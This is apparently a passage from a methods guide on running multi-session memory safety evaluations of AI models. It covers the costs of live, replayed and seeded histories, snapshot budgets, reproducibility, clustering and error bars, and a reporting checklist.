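For all 20 users this comes to about $271, nearly all of it for the tested model and $3.40 for the simulated users. DeepSeek-V3 can simulate each user for $0.02 instead of $0.17, with little effect on the results.

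Replay saves the cost of the tested model's replies during the sessions, but the model still has to answer 110 questions per user. Cheng and colleagues don't divide the $13 between replies and questions, though the questions are probably a large part of it. By the end, a conversation is 60,000 to 140,000 tokens long, and a model without a memory system rereads it for every question. At an average of 50,000 tokens, 110 questions would take 5.5 million tokens. The other two figures in the table imply a price of about $2 per million input tokens, so the questions would cost about $11 before any discount for repeated text. Recording the conversations is a further one-time cost, but every assistant tested later can use them.

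If the assistant has a memory system, the memory writer must also read the history. In *MEME* (2026), a recall benchmark, this cost ranged from $0.04 for an agent that keeps notes in one file to $1.17 for a system that compiles a small wiki, per history of about 35,000 tokens and using GPT-4.1 mini. Mem0 cost $0.10, plus another $0.01 to answer the roughly seven questions per history. Giving the model the whole transcript for each question cost $0.16 in total, so Mem0 was cheaper even with so few questions. A stronger memory writer can remove this saving. With Claude Opus 4.7, the single-file agent cost about 23 times the baseline.

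Seeding is far cheaper to run than accumulating memory. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), which doesn't measure safety, sent 1,600 requests based on 80 prepared histories for an estimated $0.10. But good seeded memories can take a lot of human work. In PersistBench, people checked 692 leakage and sycophancy samples after an automated search had filtered them. At five minutes per sample, that would take about 58 hours.

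### A budget for snapshots

A tester who wants to follow an assistant over time can rebuild its memory from the start at every checkpoint or save a snapshot along the way. Take a stream of 4,000 interactions with a checkpoint every 200, which makes 20 checkpoints. (The budget below is illustrative arithmetic, not a bill that anyone has published.) Rebuilding each time processes

$$200 + 400 + \dots + 4{,}000 = 200 \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 42{,}000$$

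interactions, whereas one pass with saved snapshots processes 4,000. Probes add the same amount to both budgets. With 40 probes per checkpoint, each paired with a memory-free run, the totals for one memory design are:

| Work | Rebuilding each time | Saving snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions processed | 42,000 | 4,000 |
| Probes with memory | 800 | 800 |
| Probes without memory | 800 | 800 |
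| Total | 43,600 | 5,600 |

The memory-free replies don't depend on the length of the history, so a tester on a tight budget could collect 40 of them and reuse them at every checkpoint. A judge also has to score all the replies.

If an interaction averages 200 tokens and costs rise in proportion to length, processing the stream once with Mem0 would cost about $2.30 at *MEME*'s prices, and rebuilding would cost about $24. With the wiki-style system, processing the stream once would cost about $27 and rebuilding about $280.

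Each rebuild gives the memory writer a new opportunity to keep or lose a fact, so a jump between two checkpoints may be due to chance. Saved snapshots all come from a single pass, so a diagnosis lost at interaction 150 usually stays lost in later snapshots. This makes the curve smoother, but one early accident can affect every later point. The tester can repeat the full pass ten times and process 40,000 interactions, slightly fewer than one set of rebuilds requires.

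#### Why probes must not write to memory

If probes wrote to memory in this example, the assistant would have stored material from up to 760 test exchanges before the last checkpoint, alongside the 4,000 real interactions, and the results would depend on the order of the probes. Read-only mode also has to cover retrieval, because some systems keep or discard memories partly based on how often they have been retrieved. In those systems, even a probe that adds no text can change which memories are kept.

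Snapshots also let testers run different tests from the same starting point. Lin and colleagues describe MemSecBench, a benchmark that has one test for what a poisoned memory does and another for whether the system can repair it. Each test starts from its own copy of the same verified memory state, so neither affects the other.

A snapshot must include everything the assistant draws on, such as search indexes and cached model states, not just the readable notes. Restoring the snapshot doesn't undo effects outside the memory. If the assistant sent an email or changed a calendar during a probe, the tester has to reset those services separately.

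### What to keep the same in a repeat run

Software runs can be hard to repeat even when no language model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the recorded output, database changes and verdict. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

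Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match, the printed text differed only in a login token's expiry time, and at least 24 of those 25 ended with the same data and verdict. In the other four, the output and verdict matched but the stored data did not. The same problem can go unnoticed in a memory test, so a tester should compare the stored memories as well as the replies.

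| What to fix | What can change otherwise |
|---|---|
| Memory text | The writer may keep different facts or word them differently |
| Prompt template | The same text may have more influence under a memory heading than as chat history |
| Writer and retriever versions | An update may change what the system stores or finds |
| Dates | A planned operation may become a past one, or a recent complaint an old one |
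| Random sampling | The same prompt may produce a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time |

The version of a company-hosted model is hard to establish because, as *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* points out, the advertised name doesn't show which weights the company served. Local models need documentation too. *BudgetBench* (2026), a test of memory strategies, bases no claims on local models without a full record of where the files came from and how they were converted. Al-Tawaha and colleagues name the exact versions of OpenClaw and SecLaw they tested, and publish their synthetic email streams with the scripts and prompts that generated them.

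#### Randomness at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a hosted system fully repeatable. *MemCode* (2026) ran the same memory system six times at temperature 0 on the LoCoMo recall benchmark, and the number of correct answers ranged from 1,199 to 1,212 out of 1,540. Small differences in the hosting service, the memory writer or the judge could each explain part of the variation.

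*Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) rebuilt the memories of three systems from the full history five times, and overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. *STALE* (2026) kept the context fixed and repeated only the questions, yet its standard deviations were larger, at 1.7 to 4.7 points, probably in part because the samples were small. These studies measure recall, not safety, but they suggest that an average over many questions can be fairly stable even when an exact repeat is impossible.

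Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model that must answer with a single word always gives its most likely one. If it would approve a dangerous plan 20% of the time at its normal temperature, it will never do so at 0, and the test will miss the risk. It's better to keep the product's temperature and ask each question several times. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it.

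#### Products that change

Tests of a consumer product can't be repeated exactly, because the company can change the product at any time and testers can't save a complete copy of its memory and restore it. They can repeat the procedure, but the assistant may have different memories by then, so a different second result doesn't show that the first was wrong.

Seeded prompts are much easier to repeat than sessions that accumulate memory, as the re-run of PersistBench showed. But running the same memories again can't show how the assistant would treat other users. How well a test can estimate that depends on how many different histories it includes.

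### Why probes that share a history are not independent

Suppose the memory writer drops the diabetes diagnosis in one of ten histories. Every probe that depends on the diagnosis then runs without it, and adding more probes to that history mostly measures the same accident again. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. They estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

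$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

Here $k$ is the number of probes per history, $n$ is the total number of probes, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that lies between histories rather than within them. Each probe counts as an independent test if $\rho$ is 0, while all the probes on one history count as a single test if $\rho$ is 1.

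With $\rho = 0.2$, ten histories with 40 probes each give

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{400}{1 + 39 \times 0.2} = \frac{400}{8.8} \approx 45,$$

while 200 histories with 2 probes each give

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{400}{1 + 1 \times 0.2} = \frac{400}{1.2} \approx 333.$$

Both designs use 400 probes. Doubling the probes in the ten-history design to 80 per history would raise the effective sample size only from 45 to about 48. No number of probes could raise it past 50, the number of histories divided by $\rho$.

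The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a tester should estimate $\rho$ from a pilot with several histories. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Those answers were clustered by prompt, not by user history, but they show how much correlation can reduce the effective sample size. If $\rho$ were 0.2 in AMemGym, the 2,200 answers for each assistant would be equivalent to only about 96 independent ones, because they come from 20 users.

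#### When a test finds no failures

The loss of information also limits how much reassurance a clean result provides. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 roughly independent prompts to reduce the chance of a clean result to 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time. Ten histories with 40 probes each fall far short of that. Even if all 400 replies were safe, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. With 200 histories and 2 probes each, the upper limit would be about 0.9%. (Treating effective tests as independent trials is an approximation.)

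#### Error bars with few histories

Standard errors should account for the clustering of replies within each history. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Another option is to resample whole histories instead of individual replies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can do this.

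Ten histories may be too few even for the correction to work well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a Bayesian model that represents the clusters gave more reliable intervals on small samples. With only one history, the result may still be informative about that history, but a tester can't estimate how much other users' results would differ.

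Two assistants are easier to compare if both receive the same histories. The tester can then subtract one assistant's score from the other's for each history, which reduces the noise from histories that are hard for both. Seeding and replay make it simple to give both assistants the same histories. In live accumulation, the conversations diverge, but the tester can still pair the results by simulated user.

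### Many seeded histories or a few live ones

The table compares three designs with 400 probes each, using made-up prices loosely based on those above. A live history costs $12, a replayed one $0.60 and a probe $0.05, while seeded memories are free once someone has written them. The last column shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a failure rate of 30%, assuming $\rho = 0.2$ for all three designs.

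| Method | Histories | Probes each | Cost | Effective tests | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live accumulation | 10 | 40 | $140 | 45 | ±13 points |
| Replay | 100 | 4 | $80 | 250 | ±6 points |
| Seeding | 200 | 2 | $20 | 333 | ±5 points |

This doesn't mean that 40 probes per live history are a waste. If a history costs $C_h$ and a probe costs $C_p$, the number of probes per history that gives the most precision for the money is

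$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C_h}{C_p} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

At these prices, the best number of probes per history is about 31 for live accumulation, 7 for replay and 1 for seeding. Once a live history is paid for, extra probes are so cheap that it makes sense to run many, even though each adds little.

Many seeded histories are clearly better value for studying how a model uses a given kind of memory, but they need to differ from one another. If one model writes the memories of 200 users from the same five themes, they may be so similar that they form five large clusters rather than 200 small ones.

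Adding more seeded histories narrows the margin in the table, but that margin covers only chance variation. If the product would never have stored the seeded memories, a precise estimate can still be far from the rate in real use. To find out what an assistant will store and do after months with a user, the tester needs live histories and should spend any extra money on more users. If the budget covers only ten users, the report should give the wide margin and describe the individual failures.

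### What to disclose about a history

The same memory system can appear to score 58%, 66% or 92%, according to *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), depending on how researchers load its memory, ask the questions and judge the answers. Readers can't interpret a safety result without similar details. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) offers a useful model for record-keeping. Its researchers keep memory records, retrieval traces, model calls and judge outputs, which lets them tell a memory failure from a scoring error. A report on a multi-session safety test should disclose:

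- who or what wrote the user's turns, the assistant's turns and the memories, and which model produced any borrowed replies
- how many separate users and histories the test included, with the number of sessions, their length and the period they cover
- how the researchers chose the facts and probes, including any search or pilot that selected cases because they caused failures
- the exact memory text at the time of each probe, or a redacted version if it came from a real person, and what the system retrieved
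- the full prompt template, including where the memories appeared and any instruction to use them
- the versions and settings of the tested model, memory writer, retriever and judge, plus the plan, region and memory settings for a consumer product
- the real dates of the sessions and probes, and any invented dates that the assistant saw
- whether probes could change memory, and how the researchers reset or copied the memory state between them
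- how the researchers ran the memory-free baseline, and whether they ran it at the same time
- the temperature, the number of answers per probe and the rule for combining them, such as counting the worst of three
- how many times the researchers rebuilt each history, and how much the results varied
- the number of histories next to the number of probes, with error bars that account for shared histories
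- any runs that crashed or that the researchers excluded, with the reasons
- the cost in money, tokens and hours of human work
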